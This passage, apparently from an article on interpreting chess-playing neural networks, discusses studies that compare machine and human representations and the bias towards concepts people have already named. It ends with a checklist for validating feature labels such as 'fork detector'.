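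*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* trained a model directly on human similarity judgements from the odd-one-out task. The model reached 61.7% accuracy, where disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%. Using it to train other models improved their accuracy by 21 to 74% in relative terms. Those models had evidently not fully learned to match these judgements from their original training data, which suggests that it matters what the human data record. Chess games record which moves people chose, but not which positions they saw as alike.

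None of these studies applies directly to chess. Almost any adult can judge whether a dog is more like a cat or a chair, and there is no correct answer, whereas chess players differ enormously in skill and some moves are better than others. Researchers can also compare networks trained on human games with networks trained only by self-play, but they have no such control for English, because no language model has learned it without human text.

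### The bias towards concepts with names

Most probes used on chess networks test for concepts that people had already named. Schut and colleagues describe this as studying only the overlap between what a machine represents and what people know. If a researcher tests 50 concepts from chess books and finds them all, the network may seem to represent positions just as people do, even if those concepts account for a small part of what it computes.

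A larger study of vision models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), shows how serious this could be. It described each of 162 models with 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Human raters then looked at the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

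The shared dimensions were also better at predicting human choices. The researchers predicted the odd one out 42% of the time using the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions and 37% of the time using the other half, compared with 33% for guessing. But how widely a dimension was shared had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much it contributed to its own model's similarity table. An interpreter who reported only the dimensions with names would make the models look more human than they are and leave out other dimensions that matter just as much.

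The bias can also hide similarities between a network and skilled players. Players may have no name for many of their chunks, and a verbal task barely affected their memory for positions. A network could share some of those unnamed patterns with masters and still do badly when tested for concepts from chess books.

### Checks before naming a feature

Before calling a feature "fork" or "castled king", an interpreter should run these checks:

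1. **Define the concept before looking at examples.** The definition should include near misses. A fork feature should respond to forks by any piece, but not to a check alone.

2. **Count both kinds of error on ordinary positions.** How often is the feature active without the concept, and how often does the concept occur without activating it? The strongest examples can't answer either question.

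3. **Use controls that remove the learning or the meaning.** In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a higher similarity score (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score alone is not evidence of learning. Lovering, Forde and colleagues, in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a different control for a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board. They moved every cell to a random new place, in the same way on every board. This kept the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones.

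4. **Test simpler explanations.** The feature may follow the number of pieces, the stage of the game, particular squares or the player's rating.

5. **Change the feature and watch the moves.** Some of the test positions should contain the concept but make the usual response a mistake. Lovering and colleagues also built positions that the program could win only by using a given pattern correctly. They caution that passing such a test isn't enough to show that a network has the concept. They also didn't test whether failing to recognise a pattern caused the program to misuse it.

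6. **Repeat the analysis.** The feature should reappear with another random seed and another set of positions.

7. **Measure what has no name.** Keep only the named features, remove the rest, and report how much the network's move probabilities change.

A feature that fails one of these checks may still fit a narrower name. "Raises the score of knight moves that threaten something" is clumsier than "fork detector", but it describes the head in Maia-3 much better.
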